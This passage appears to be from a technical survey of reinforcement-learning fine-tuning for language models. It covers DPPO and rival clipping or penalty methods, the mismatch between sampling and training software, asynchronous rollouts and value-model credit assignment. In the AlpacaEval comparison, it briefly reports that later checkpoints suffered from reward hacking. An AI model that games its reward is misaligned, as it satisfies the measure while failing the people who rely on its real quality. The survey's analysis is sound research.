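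The alternative version for long responses replaces the penalty with $4\xi \bar{D}$, where $\bar{D}$ is the expected sum of the total variations along a response. This penalty doesn't grow with the square of the length. But the surrogate gain is at most $2\xi\bar{D}$, so the right-hand side is never positive. This version therefore limits how much worse a policy can get but can't guarantee that it improves.

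The bounds support measuring total variation, because it controls the error in the surrogate, and they show why longer responses require more caution. They don't justify any threshold that researchers use in practice, so the case for DPPO must depend on experiments.

### How DPPO works

DPPO multiplies each token's term in the objective by a mask:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[\sum_t M_t\, r_t A_t\Big], \qquad M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } A_t(r_t - 1) > 0 \text{ and } D_t > \delta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

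In DPPO, a token stops contributing if the distribution has changed by more than $\delta$ ($D_t > \delta$) and the update would push the token's ratio $r_t$ further from 1. PPO uses the same rule with $|r_t - 1| > \epsilon$ in place of $D_t > \delta$, and both methods always keep updates that bring a ratio back towards 1.

Computing $D_t$ exactly requires storing the probability of every vocabulary token at every position, which takes too much memory, so Qi and colleagues offer two approximations.

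- The binary version compares the sampled token with everything else. For total variation, $D_t$ is then just $|\pi(y_t) - \mu(y_t)|$.
- The top-K version tracks the 20 most likely tokens and the sampled one, and puts the rest into a single group. The sampling software they used could return no more than 20 probabilities per step.

Both versions can underestimate the change. If the policy samples a token whose probability stays at 0.5 while another token falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and a third rises from 0 to 0.4, the binary estimate is zero but the true total variation is 0.4. The top-K version would normally detect this change, because the most likely tokens hold nearly all the probability. In an RLHF run, the top 20 tokens held 99.4% of it at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. Even so, the two versions performed about equally well on a 30-billion-parameter model.

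The table compares PPO with the binary versions at the thresholds that Qi and colleagues used in most of their large experiments.

| Rule | A token at 0.0001 can rise to | A token at 0.99 can fall to |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 0.00012 | 0.792 |
| DPPO, total variation, $\delta = 0.2$ | 0.2001 | 0.790 |
| DPPO, KL divergence, $\delta = 0.05$ | 0.049 | 0.92 |

Only the KL version limits the common token much more tightly than PPO does. At $\delta = 0.2$, the total variation version lets every token's probability fall at least as far as PPO does. It even allows the paper's example of a dangerous change, a fall from 0.99 to 0.80, because the difference is only 0.19. Both versions still beat the baselines, so the total variation version's success must come almost entirely from letting rare tokens change more, which supports only half of the original argument.

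### Relaxing the limit for rare tokens

Qi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on math problems with GRPO and removed the clipping limits for tokens whose probability fell below a chosen cutoff. With the cutoff at 0.1, the reward rose much faster than with ordinary clipping. Most of the tokens that GRPO clipped had a probability below about 0.15, and many came from positions where the model spread its probability across many possible next tokens.

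Removing both limits worked best. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but hardly sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit, which let the probabilities of rare tokens in failed responses fall freely, made early learning much faster, but entropy later collapsed and the reward dropped.

Low overall clipping rates, like those in Ahmadian and colleagues' short RLHF runs, can hide this effect. *BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 20% of all clipping in GRPO training blocked probability increases for tokens with probabilities below 0.2. That share was as much as 60% during the first 50 steps, when entropy was falling fastest.

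Qi and colleagues also listed the 50 tokens that GRPO clipped most often in a 4-billion-parameter model. The lists include numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", which they consider essential to reasoning. But "the" and the comma also appear. The lists don't adjust for how often each token occurs, so they don't show that GRPO clips reasoning words at a higher rate than other tokens.

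### Results on larger models

The main experiments used about 13,000 math problems and tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Four of the five set-ups used mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion parameters, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The fifth used an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. The baselines were CISPO, described below, and GRPO with a slightly raised upper limit.

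Qi and colleagues report that DPPO learned faster and finished higher in all five set-ups. GRPO collapsed in one of them and CISPO in another. DPPO also beat baselines that used router replay, which makes the training software send each token through the same parts of the network as the sampling software did. These are large qualitative differences, but the paper shows them as training curves rather than final scores with error ranges. None of the baselines had a value model.

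For RLHF, they trained models with 4 and 9 billion parameters against a learned reward model, and DPPO again raised the reward faster than GRPO. They also tested a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare a model's responses with those of a reference system.

| Model | Win rate adjusted for length | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
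| Before RLHF | 59.4% | 69.4% | 3,147 |
| GRPO | 77.1% | 72.2% | 1,756 |
| DPPO | 80.9% | 79.9% | 2,003 |

These scores come from step 150, when DPPO's reward was 51.3 and GRPO's was 36.7. Later checkpoints had higher rewards but lower AlpacaEval scores, which Qi and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. A faster optimizer can start reward hacking sooner, so comparing the methods at the same step rather than at each one's best checkpoint may favour either one.

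### A higher limit, a capped weight or a whole-response ratio

DAPO, an open training system from 2025, keeps PPO's clipping rule but raises the upper limit from 1.2 to 1.28. This change, called clip-higher, is meant to slow entropy collapse. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that PPO's upper limit lowers entropy and its lower limit raises it. With equal limits, entropy falls overall, even when the rewards are random.

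Clip-higher hardly helps the rarest tokens. A token with probability 0.0001 can now reach 0.000128 instead of 0.00012. Li and colleagues calculate that letting a token at 0.08 rise by 0.4 would require a limit of about 6. A limit that high would no longer restrict common tokens.

The Chinese company MiniMax took another approach with CISPO, which limits a token's weight but never removes its gradient:

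$$\min(r_t, C)\; A_t\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$$

With $C = 5$, CISPO gives a token whose ratio has reached 100 a weight of 5, whereas PPO would ignore it if its advantage were positive. The probabilities of rare tokens can therefore keep rising, but so can those of all other tokens. *DISPO* (2026) notes that CISPO has no trust region. This may explain why CISPO collapsed in one of Qi and colleagues' large runs.

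GSPO applies one limit to the whole response. It takes the ratio of the response's new and old probabilities and adjusts it for length:

$$s(y) = \left(\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/T}$$

The limits are very narrow because $s$ is an average over many tokens. *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations* (2026) sets them at 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above. The upper limit allows a whole 1,000-token response to become about 49% more likely.

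Averaging makes the ratio less noisy but doesn't solve the problem of rare tokens. In a 1,000-token response where nothing else changes, raising one token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.00015 pushes the ratio past the upper limit. If the advantage is positive, all 1,000 tokens then stop contributing to the gradient. Lowering one token's probability from 0.99 to 0.792 would not push the ratio past the lower limit.

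### Limits that depend on the token's probability

Other methods keep clipping but make the limits wider for rare tokens. Cai and colleagues start from an approximation of the KL divergence for small changes:

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_a \mu(a)\,(r_a - 1)^2$$

At a ratio of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.8 contributes 0.016 to this sum, and a token with a probability of 0.01 contributes 0.0002. The RIPO method sets the same limit on every token's contribution, so the ratio for a token with probability $\mu$ can differ from 1 by up to $\sqrt{\delta/\mu}$. The largest allowed change in a token's probability is therefore proportional to $\sqrt{\mu}$ under RIPO, compared with $\mu$ under PPO. DPPO's binary total variation limit allows the same change for every token.

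Cai and colleagues compared RIPO with several other rules, using GRPO's method to estimate advantages in every case. DCPO also adapts its limits to the token's probability, and GMPO, like GSPO, averages ratios over the response. The table gives the average score on seven math competitions.

| Method | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
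| GRPO | 11.2 | 6.4 | 25.7 | 28.5 |
| DAPO | 12.4 | 7.4 | 27.1 | 30.6 |
| GSPO | 13.3 | 7.2 | 26.8 | 32.1 |
| GMPO | 13.9 | 7.4 | 28.4 | 35.3 |
| DCPO | 14.8 | 6.9 | 27.8 | 34.5 |
| RIPO | 15.4 | 8.6 | 30.1 | 38.5 |

Every alternative beat GRPO on every model. The ranking among them is less certain, because the other methods ran with their default settings. Widening both limits was important, as it was in the relaxed-clipping experiment. When RIPO's upper limit was much wider than its lower one, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 43.8 to less than 29.

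At the default $\delta$ of 0.05, RIPO's limits are wider than PPO's even for common tokens, because $\sqrt{0.05/\mu}$ is never below 0.22 and PPO's limit is 0.2. RIPO's results therefore support giving rare tokens wider limits, but they don't show that common tokens need tighter ones.

Cai and colleagues also tested the rule in PPO with a value model, which few of these studies use. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it raised accuracy from 58.0% to 61.1% for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 93.2% to 94.4% for a 14-billion-parameter one. Two models of intermediate size improved by 2.4 and 1.8 points. With about 1,000 test problems, any one of these gains could be due to chance, but all four models improved. DAPO's limits raised accuracy by up to 1.7 points for three of the models and lowered it by 0.9 points for the fourth.

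BandPO derives its limits from a chosen measure of divergence. For each token, it calculates the highest and lowest ratios that keep the whole distribution within $\delta$ of where it started. In the extreme case, all other tokens always keep their relative proportions, so the calculation needs only the sampled token's probability. For total variation, the limits are $1 \pm \delta/\mu$, the same as in binary DPPO. BandPO's KL version also matches DPPO's binary KL version, and both teams chose $\delta = 0.05$. Li and colleagues' results are therefore close to an independent test of DPPO.

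The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems. Each of the four models was trained three times, and 32 samples were taken per problem. The "relaxed" version of BandPO gives common tokens the same upper limit as clip-higher.

| Method | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Qwen, 3 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.4% | 17.6% | 49.0% | 44.1% |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 39.5% | 20.5% | 48.4% | 46.6% |
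| BandPO, relaxed | 39.3% | 20.5% | 50.6% | 47.2% |
| BandPO | 40.4% | 22.0% | 51.4% | 47.4% |

Relaxing the limit for common tokens lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This is the most direct evidence that common tokens need tighter limits, but the effect is small. BandPO's lead also depends on its threshold, $\delta$. On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO was slightly less accurate than clip-higher at both $\delta = 0.03$ and $\delta = 0.10$.

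Final entropy was about ten times higher with BandPO than with GRPO, although the two clipped a similar share of tokens. BandPO almost never stopped a rare token's probability from rising and clipped common tokens more often. This suggests that which tokens a method clips matters more than how many.

### Replacing clipping with a penalty

Clipping removes a token's gradient suddenly, and it does nothing to bring back a token that has moved too far. A penalty can do both jobs smoothly. Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, use an objective from earlier robotics-style research:

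$$r_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\epsilon}(r_t - 1)^2$$

For a positive advantage, CFPO's objective is highest at $r_t = 1 + \epsilon$, which is PPO's upper limit. The gradient shrinks as the ratio approaches that point and reverses beyond it. CFPO addresses only the sudden loss of the gradient under PPO's clipping. It still depends on the ratio, so it treats rare and common tokens as unequally as PPO does.

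On math problems, GRPO became unstable when it reused each batch about eight times, and in most set-ups it had collapsed by 16 reuses. CFPO lasted longer, although training still broke down at 16 for two of the three base models. The methods reached similar accuracy on most tests, but CFPO did worse on GSM8K with two of those models, partly because it produced more unfinished answers and answers in the wrong language.

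In RLHF with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Çağatan and colleagues compared CFPO with a clipped version of RLOO.

| Measure | Before RLHF | Clipped RLOO | CFPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 5.2% | 7.3% | 11.3% |
| AlpacaEval, raw | 3.5% | 18.2% | 17.1% |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 59.6 | 47.0 | 55.6 |
| Average of six general tests | 0.603 | 0.531 | 0.577 |

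Much of RLOO's raw win rate came from longer answers. CFPO preserved more of the model's original abilities, but it also changed the policy more slowly. Stopping RLOO earlier might have preserved those abilities too, so the experiment doesn't show that the shape of the penalty preserved them.

In June 2026, Yao and colleagues combined this kind of penalty with DPPO's measure of change. Their method, DRPO, multiplies the penalty by the token's old probability, so that its gradient gives each token the weight

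$$w_t = 1 \mp \frac{|\pi(y_t) - \mu(y_t)|}{\delta}$$

The sign is minus when the update moves the token's probability away from its old value and plus when the update moves it back. The weight should therefore shrink to zero as the change approaches $\delta$ and become negative beyond $\delta$.

In six set-ups, some of them with 8-bit arithmetic, DRPO matched or beat the best baseline result. GRPO and the ratio-based penalty often collapsed in the 8-bit runs. DPPO was usually stable but sometimes learned more slowly. Even training with no limit sometimes did well, although performance dropped during training in three set-ups, including one where accuracy fell from 25% to 17%.

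The explanation for DRPO's success is doubtful, however. Yao and colleagues report using $\delta = 12.5$, but a probability can't change by more than 1, so by their formula the weight always stays between 0.92 and 1.08 and can't reach zero or reverse the update. Either their code scales the threshold differently from the formula, or the improvement comes from something other than the correction they describe.

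### Criticisms of DPPO

Researchers disagree about how sensitive DPPO is to its threshold. Qi and colleagues found similar results for total variation thresholds between 0.10 and 0.20. When Yao and colleagues tuned DPPO for comparison with DRPO, the best threshold was 0.15 in 16-bit arithmetic but 0.6 when both sampling and training used 8 bits. A developer who changes the numerical precision may therefore have to retune DPPO.

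Another criticism is that DPPO applies the same threshold at every position. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an early change affects everything that follows. Their version of the bound weights each token in proportion to the number of tokens still to come, so in a 1,000-token response the first token has about ten times the weight of the 900th. Their method, CPPO, sets stricter limits for early tokens and also tightens them when the preceding text has drifted. They report higher average AIME scores than with a uniform threshold. However, the bound describes the worst case, and a late token can still determine whether the final answer is right.

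In *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) object to how DPPO decides whether an update would increase the divergence. DPPO measures the change across the distribution but determines its direction from the sampled token alone. Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50 and now have 0.70, 0.12 and 0.18. If the policy samples the second token and its advantage is positive, top-K DPPO blocks the update because that token's probability has already risen. But raising it further would take probability mostly from the first token, which has risen far more, and so would bring the distribution closer to the old one.

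For the KL divergence, a small increase in the sampled token $k$ changes the divergence in proportion to

$$(\pi_k - \mu_k) - \sum_i \pi_i(\pi_i - \mu_i)$$

In the example, the expression equals $0.02 - 0.155$, which is negative, so the update reduces the divergence. Zhou and colleagues use the expression's sign instead of DPPO's test and report better training across model sizes and levels of precision. The two rules are identical under the binary KL approximation, so the criticism doesn't apply to the version that Qi and colleagues recommend for its simplicity.

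The studies of CPPO, DRPO and the new direction test all share authors with DPPO and use it as the baseline to beat. They show that its details can be improved, but they are not independent checks of its advantage over ratio clipping. The BandPO and RIPO experiments are better evidence on that point because they come from other groups, and both found that models learned more when the limits gave rare tokens more room.

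## What happens when the software that samples text and the software that trains on it disagree?

Sampling programs such as vLLM produce text quickly but don't train the model, so a second program, such as FSDP, computes the updates. Given the same weights, the two programs assign tokens slightly different probabilities because their arithmetic isn't exact. Researchers call this difference the training-inference mismatch.

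The sampling and training programs give most tokens nearly the same probability. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compares them on one sentence from an 8-billion-parameter model. They nearly agreed on most words, but after "The problem states", the sampling program continued with "that", while the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a line break. Yao, Liu and colleagues, who described this mismatch in August 2025, found tokens to which the sampling program gave a probability of 1 and the training program gave 0.

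### Why the same weights give different probabilities

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. BF16, the usual 16-bit format for training language models, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.003 to 1 therefore rounds back to 1, and so does adding another 0.003. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to about 1.0078.

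The two programs add numbers in different orders because they use different kernels, the GPU routines for operations such as matrix multiplication. Kernels split long sums into blocks, and the split can depend on the batch size, which is the number of responses the GPU processes at once. So even one program can give the same text different probabilities when the batch size changes. The sampling program also produces a response one token at a time, while the training program processes all the tokens in parallel.

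Mixture-of-experts models can turn a small rounding error into a large one. A router scores many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied, a rounding error can change which one the router picks, so the token passes through different weights.

### The effect on rare tokens

Suppose the training program gives three tokens a probability 0.0005 higher than the sampling program does.

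| Sampling program | Training program | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9005 | 1.0006 |
| 0.01 | 0.0105 | 1.05 |
| 0.001 | 0.0015 | 1.5 |

The absolute error is the same, but the rarest token's ratio is outside PPO's usual limit of 1.2. If that token's advantage is positive, clipping removes it from the update even though the policy hasn't changed. Qi and colleagues observed this pattern in a 30-billion-parameter model with identical weights in both programs. The ratio varied widely for rare tokens while total variation stayed stable, which is another argument for their method, DPPO.

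The table exaggerates the contrast because real errors are not equal in absolute size. Rounding affects the logits, and an error of $e$ in a token's own logit changes its log-probability by about $(1-p)\,e$, where $p$ is the token's probability. An error of 0.01 therefore changes the ratio by about 0.1% for a token with probability 0.9 and by about 1% for a token with probability 0.001. Rare tokens still have noisier ratios, but even a rare token needs a logit error of about 0.4 to reach a ratio of 1.5.

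Because the ratio for a whole response is the product of its token ratios, the mismatch also grows with length.

### Stale rollouts

Rollouts also become outdated because the weights change with each update on a batch, and asynchronous training makes them more outdated. In synchronous training, the whole system waits for the slowest response, which may involve thousands of tokens or several calls to a search engine. An asynchronous system keeps generating text while it updates the weights, so some rollouts come from a policy that is several updates old. The number of updates between that policy and the current one is called the policy lag.

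The probability ratio combines the difference between the two programs with the change caused by training updates. Suppose the sampling program gives a token a probability of 0.010, the training program gives it 0.012 with the same weights, and later updates raise this to 0.0132. The full ratio is $1.2 \times 1.1 = 1.32$. Smaller updates would bring the second factor closer to 1 but would not change the first.

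Li and Liu argue that correcting each token separately leaves a bias that is tolerable when it comes only from policy updates, but not when kernels and expert routing add a large mismatch. The zero-mismatch study also cites evidence that PPO's clipping works against stale rollouts but fails against numerical mismatch.

### Reweighting the tokens

Yao and colleagues proposed truncated importance sampling (TIS), which multiplies each token's contribution to the update by

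$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y_t \mid s_t)},\; C\right)$$

Both programs compute the token's probability using the model weights that generated the response. In the table's last row, the token would count 1.5 times as much, because the sampling program produces it less often than the training program would. The cap $C$ limits how much a token can count, as in CISPO.

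The workshop paper *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that TIS stabilizes training even when the sampling program uses heavily reduced precision. Several open training libraries adopted TIS within three weeks after it was first announced. verl's *Rollout Correction* documentation covers both importance weights and rejection sampling, which discards unreliable samples.

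Later results are mixed. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that TIS delayed collapse but did not prevent it. In the DPPO paper, Qi and colleagues found that capping the weights made training collapse sooner, perhaps because the cap mostly affects rare tokens. In the zero-mismatch study, however, TIS did nearly as well as training without any mismatch when it was combined with a rule that discarded whole responses with too much mismatch.

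### Removing the mismatch

In their 2025 paper, Qi and colleagues recommend replacing BF16 with FP16, an older 16-bit format that divides its bits differently.

| | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Bits for the range (exponent) | 8 | 5 |
| Bits for precision (fraction) | 7 | 10 |
| Next number after 1 | 1.0078 | 1.00098 |
| Largest number | $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ | about 66,000 |

FP16 is eight times as precise as BF16, and it made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. But its range is narrow, so small gradients can round to zero. The standard solution is to multiply the loss by a large number before computing the gradients and divide the gradients by the same number afterwards.

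To compare methods, they built a test from the 1,460 problems in the MATH dataset that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 20% to 80% of 40 sampled answers. A sound method should reach nearly 100% accuracy on these problems during training, and they suggest 95% as a pass mark.

With BF16, GRPO's training accuracy peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another, then collapsed. Adding TIS raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. A method that corrected and filtered whole responses remained stable but learned slowly and never exceeded 95%. With FP16, training accuracy reached 99%, and the score on AIME 2024 was 39%, compared with 34% for the best stable BF16 method. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered with FP16, and even a policy gradient without clipping worked.

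Scores before reinforcement learning were similar in FP16 and BF16, so FP16 does not by itself make the model better at math. Sampling in 32-bit precision also stabilized BF16 training, but it made sampling almost three times slower. FP16 also improved training in a 14-billion-parameter model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Qi and colleagues warn that FP16's narrow range could cause difficulties in extremely large models. FP16 also doesn't help developers who want the speed of 8-bit arithmetic.

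VeXact is a sampling program that produces exactly the same probabilities as the training program, because it uses the same kernels and always adds numbers in the same order. This makes it somewhat slower. The zero-mismatch study compared VeXact with vLLM in REINFORCE training, using only one update per batch to rule out stale rollouts. For a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, the vLLM run began to decline after step 280, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached 0.534. Since the runs differed only in the sampling program, this is strong evidence that mismatch alone can cause a collapse.

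For mixture-of-experts models, routing replay, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a partial remedy that takes less compute. The sampling program records which experts process each token, and the training program uses the same ones. This prevents a near-tie between experts from sending a token through different weights in the two programs, but it doesn't remove the other rounding errors. DPPO without replay did better than GRPO and CISPO with it. Adding replay improved DPPO further, so the two methods seem to solve partly different problems.

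### Which updates cause the collapse?

In the DPPO paper, Qi and colleagues used the same 1,460 problems to find which updates make training collapse. They chose BF16 to expose unstable methods. Each batch had 64 problems with eight responses each, and they updated the policy four times per batch.

The first finding is that training still needs a trust region, which limits how far the policy moves, even at the low learning rates often used for language models (around one in a million). Two methods without a trust region, CISPO and an ordinary policy gradient with importance weights, collapsed as the mismatch grew. DPPO, which has one, kept the mismatch low and reached nearly perfect accuracy.

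The second finding concerns which old probabilities a method measures change from. Many training libraries recompute them with the training program and clip relative to those values. Suppose the sampling program gave a token a probability of 0.9, the training program gives it 0.4 with the same weights, and an update lowers this to 0.35. The ratio to the recomputed probability is 0.875, so PPO would let a negative advantage lower the token's probability further. If the ratio were computed from the sampling probability instead, it would be 0.39, and PPO would block that further decrease.

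A method with clipping based on recomputed probabilities collapsed, and so did DPPO when Qi and colleagues switched it to recomputed probabilities. They conclude that the trust region must be based on the sampling probabilities. This also reduces training compute by about 25%, because the program doesn't have to recompute the probabilities.

However, anchoring to the sampling probabilities is not always enough. The zero-mismatch researchers used GRPO to train a different, 1.7-billion-parameter model on the same problems. The reward fell to about 0.4 with sampling probabilities and eventually to almost zero with recomputed ones, while VeXact kept it near 0.93. The researchers suspect that updates can improve the model as the training program runs it without improving the text that the sampling program produces.

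Their experiment also shows how a developer could miss the problem. With recomputed probabilities, the measured KL divergence between the old and new policies stayed almost flat for 700 steps, although the reward was already falling. That measurement leaves out the sampling program. The difference between the two programs is a better warning sign, since Qi and colleagues saw it grow before each collapse in their 2025 experiments.

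Qi and colleagues looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilize the unstable policy gradient. Blocking updates on tokens with negative advantages was enough if it covered those whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 from its sampling value. These made up at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 did not prevent collapse, and neither did a threshold of 0.5 based on recomputed probabilities. They think strongly penalizing a high-probability token may damage what the model has learned.

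They assumed that updates on rewarded tokens were usually safe and tested the restriction only on penalized ones. The experiment therefore shows that the restriction on penalized tokens is sufficient, but not that large changes to rewarded tokens are harmless. A fall of 0.5 in a token's probability may also come mostly from the mismatch between the two programs. In the example above, the probability is 0.55 below its sampling value, but the update lowered it by only 0.05. This could explain why the restriction worked only when it used the sampling probabilities.

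### How far does the test generalize?

The test is useful because the model can already solve the problems, so a failure is hard to blame on them. But it measures accuracy on the same 1,460 problems used for training, and with batches of 64, the model sees all of them about once every 23 batches. Qi and colleagues recommend treating a failure as a strong warning but not treating a pass as a guarantee. The three findings come from one small model, automatically checked math problems, and methods without a value model, so they may not apply to PPO with a learned reward model.

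The need for a trust region also depends on the mismatch. In the 2025 paper, which used the same model and problems, a policy gradient without clipping succeeded once both programs used FP16. Larger runs partly support the first finding, since CISPO also collapsed on a 30-billion-parameter model. The safest conclusion is that methods without a trust region are risky when the mismatch is large, even at a low learning rate.

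### Asynchronous training without clipping

*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method from NVIDIA that drops PPO's clipping and value model. The method generates one response per prompt and can use each response as soon as it is finished, whereas GRPO must wait for a whole group. It computes the advantage as the response's reward minus the average reward in the batch, and makes only one update per batch.

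FlashREINFORCE controls drift by accepting or rejecting whole responses. For each sampled token, it calculates the binary KL divergence, which DPPO also uses, between the policy that generated the response and the current one. It then averages these values over the response and discards the response if the average exceeds a threshold $\delta$. The objective is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{accepted}} A_i\,\rho_i$$

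where $B$ is the number of responses in the batch, including rejected ones, $A_i$ is the advantage of response $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the average probability ratio of its tokens. Averaging within each response prevents long failures from counting more than short ones. When Hu and colleagues averaged over all tokens in the batch instead, the share of responses that hit the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% in about 150 updates.

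The reason to reject a whole response is that an unlikely token also affects the text after it. Removing only that token from the update still trains the policy on the rest of the response, in a context that the current policy might rarely produce. In a comparison using the same threshold, training that filtered single tokens collapsed by step 1,237, while training that filtered whole responses remained stable through step 2,160.

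The longest run used the same 1,460 problems and 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a policy lag of about four. Over 6,000 updates, average accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. Accuracy without the filter was 30.6% at about the same point. The unfiltered run had no trust region, yet it levelled off instead of collapsing, which further limits the first finding of the DPPO experiments. It may have avoided collapse because it made only one update per batch.

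The filter can also miss large changes in a few tokens, because it averages over the whole response. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01, its binary KL divergence is about 4.5, which adds less than 0.0006 to the average in an 8,000-token response. The threshold in this run was 0.005, so the filter would accept a response with several of the large changes that Qi and colleagues blame for collapse. Training was stable anyway, so such changes may be less dangerous in this set-up, or may occur less often.

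On a 30-billion-parameter model that could run Python code, FlashREINFORCE averaged 67.1% on three math benchmarks after 800 updates, against 60.3% for GRPO. It did so with a policy lag of about eight, compared with about one for GRPO. Using one response per prompt is probably not the main reason for the gain, because when Hu and colleagues gave a method with four responses per prompt the same filter and loss, the average difference in accuracy was below half a percentage point. They acknowledge that a value model could assign credit more precisely in tasks with many turns.

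### Stale advantages

Correcting the probability ratio leaves another problem for asynchronous PPO. The advantage of a token depends on what came after it, and in a stale rollout the old policy wrote that continuation. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, published in October 2026, correct both the ratio and the advantage. Their method keeps the value model but changes the GAE formula to

$$A_t = \delta_t + \sum_{j>t} (\gamma\lambda)^{j-t}\, \bar r_j\, \delta_j$$

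where $\delta_j$ is the residual at token $j$ and $\bar r_j$ is its probability ratio, clipped to a fixed interval. Later tokens count for more if the current policy is more likely to choose them.

In the earlier example "Yes it is", the residuals were 0.08, −0.20, 0.26 and 0.30, so the advantage of "Yes" was 0.44 with $\lambda = 1$. If the current policy is half as likely to continue with "it", and the lower limit for $\bar r_j$ is 0.8, the residual of "it" is multiplied by 0.8 and becomes −0.16. The advantage of "Yes" then rises to 0.48, because a poor continuation counts less against it when the current policy is less likely to produce that continuation.

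In the policy update, COPC ignores tokens whose ratios fall outside set limits, a rule it takes from SAO, another asynchronous method with a value model. The table compares the methods' average accuracy in math with tools, using a 4-billion-parameter model, and in answering questions with a search engine, using a 3-billion-parameter model. AReaL, also asynchronous, was the strongest of the other methods on both tasks.

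| Method | Math with tools | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous PPO | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| AReaL | 48.3% | 41.8% |
| COPC without the advantage correction | 48.1% | 40.8% |
| COPC | 50.3% | 44.6% |

Correcting the advantages added 2.2 points in math and 3.8 in search. In search, most of the other asynchronous methods collapsed late in training, and COPC also declined sharply without this correction. The two corrections interact. Loosening the limits on the advantage correction improved accuracy when the limits on the policy update were strict, but reduced it when those limits were loose.

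Hu and colleagues found similar final math accuracy whether rollouts were 8 or 64 steps old. A training step took 239 seconds, compared with 237 for asynchronous PPO and 411 for synchronous PPO.

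## Why is the value model hard to train on text?

At every token of an unfinished response, PPO's value model predicts the reward that the finished response will earn. For a math problem with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the ideal prediction is the policy's chance of success from that point:

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t] = P(\text{right answer} \mid s_t)$$

Only the last token gets a score. For a 5,000-token solution, the value model makes 5,000 predictions but has only one number to check them against. If the answer is wrong, that number doesn't show whether the mistake came at token 300 or token 4,800. Working out which choices led to the reward is called credit assignment. The right predictions also change during training, because a better policy is more likely to succeed from the same point.

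### How the final reward fades

In the GAE formula, only the last residual contains the score. For a token $d$ tokens from the end, that residual has a weight of $\lambda^d$.

| Distance from the end | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0.999$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100 tokens | 0.006 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 1,000 tokens | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | 0.00004 | 0.37 | 1 |
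| 10,000 tokens | $2 \times 10^{-223}$ | $2 \times 10^{-44}$ | 0.00005 | 1 |

When generalized advantage estimation (GAE) uses the common setting of λ = 0.95, the advantage of an early token consists almost entirely of changes in the value model's predictions over the next few dozen tokens. This does no harm if the predictions are accurate, because a good step raises the predicted chance of success, but if they are inaccurate, the policy trains on the value model's errors.

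The same $\lambda$ usually sets the value model's own training target. With $\gamma = 1$, no KL penalty and $n$ tokens left, the target is

$$\hat G_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{j=1}^{n-1} \lambda^{j-1}\, V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+j}) + \lambda^{n-1} R$$

At $\lambda = 0.95$, half the weight in each training target in a long response falls on the value model's own predictions for the next 14 tokens. Training therefore mostly makes each prediction agree with slightly later ones, and information about the score takes many updates to reach the earlier tokens. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is $R$.

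If $\lambda = 1$ for the policy as well, the advantage becomes $R - V(s_t)$, so every token in a correct solution gets a positive advantage, including the tokens of a mistake that the model later corrected. The value model then serves only as a baseline. PPO needs both $\lambda < 1$ and accurate value predictions to separate helpful from harmful steps within one response.

### Can value models tell good steps from bad ones?

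In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) checked a value model's predictions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH dataset and sampled 256 continuations after each reasoning step in its solutions. They treated the share of continuations that reached the right answer as the true value.

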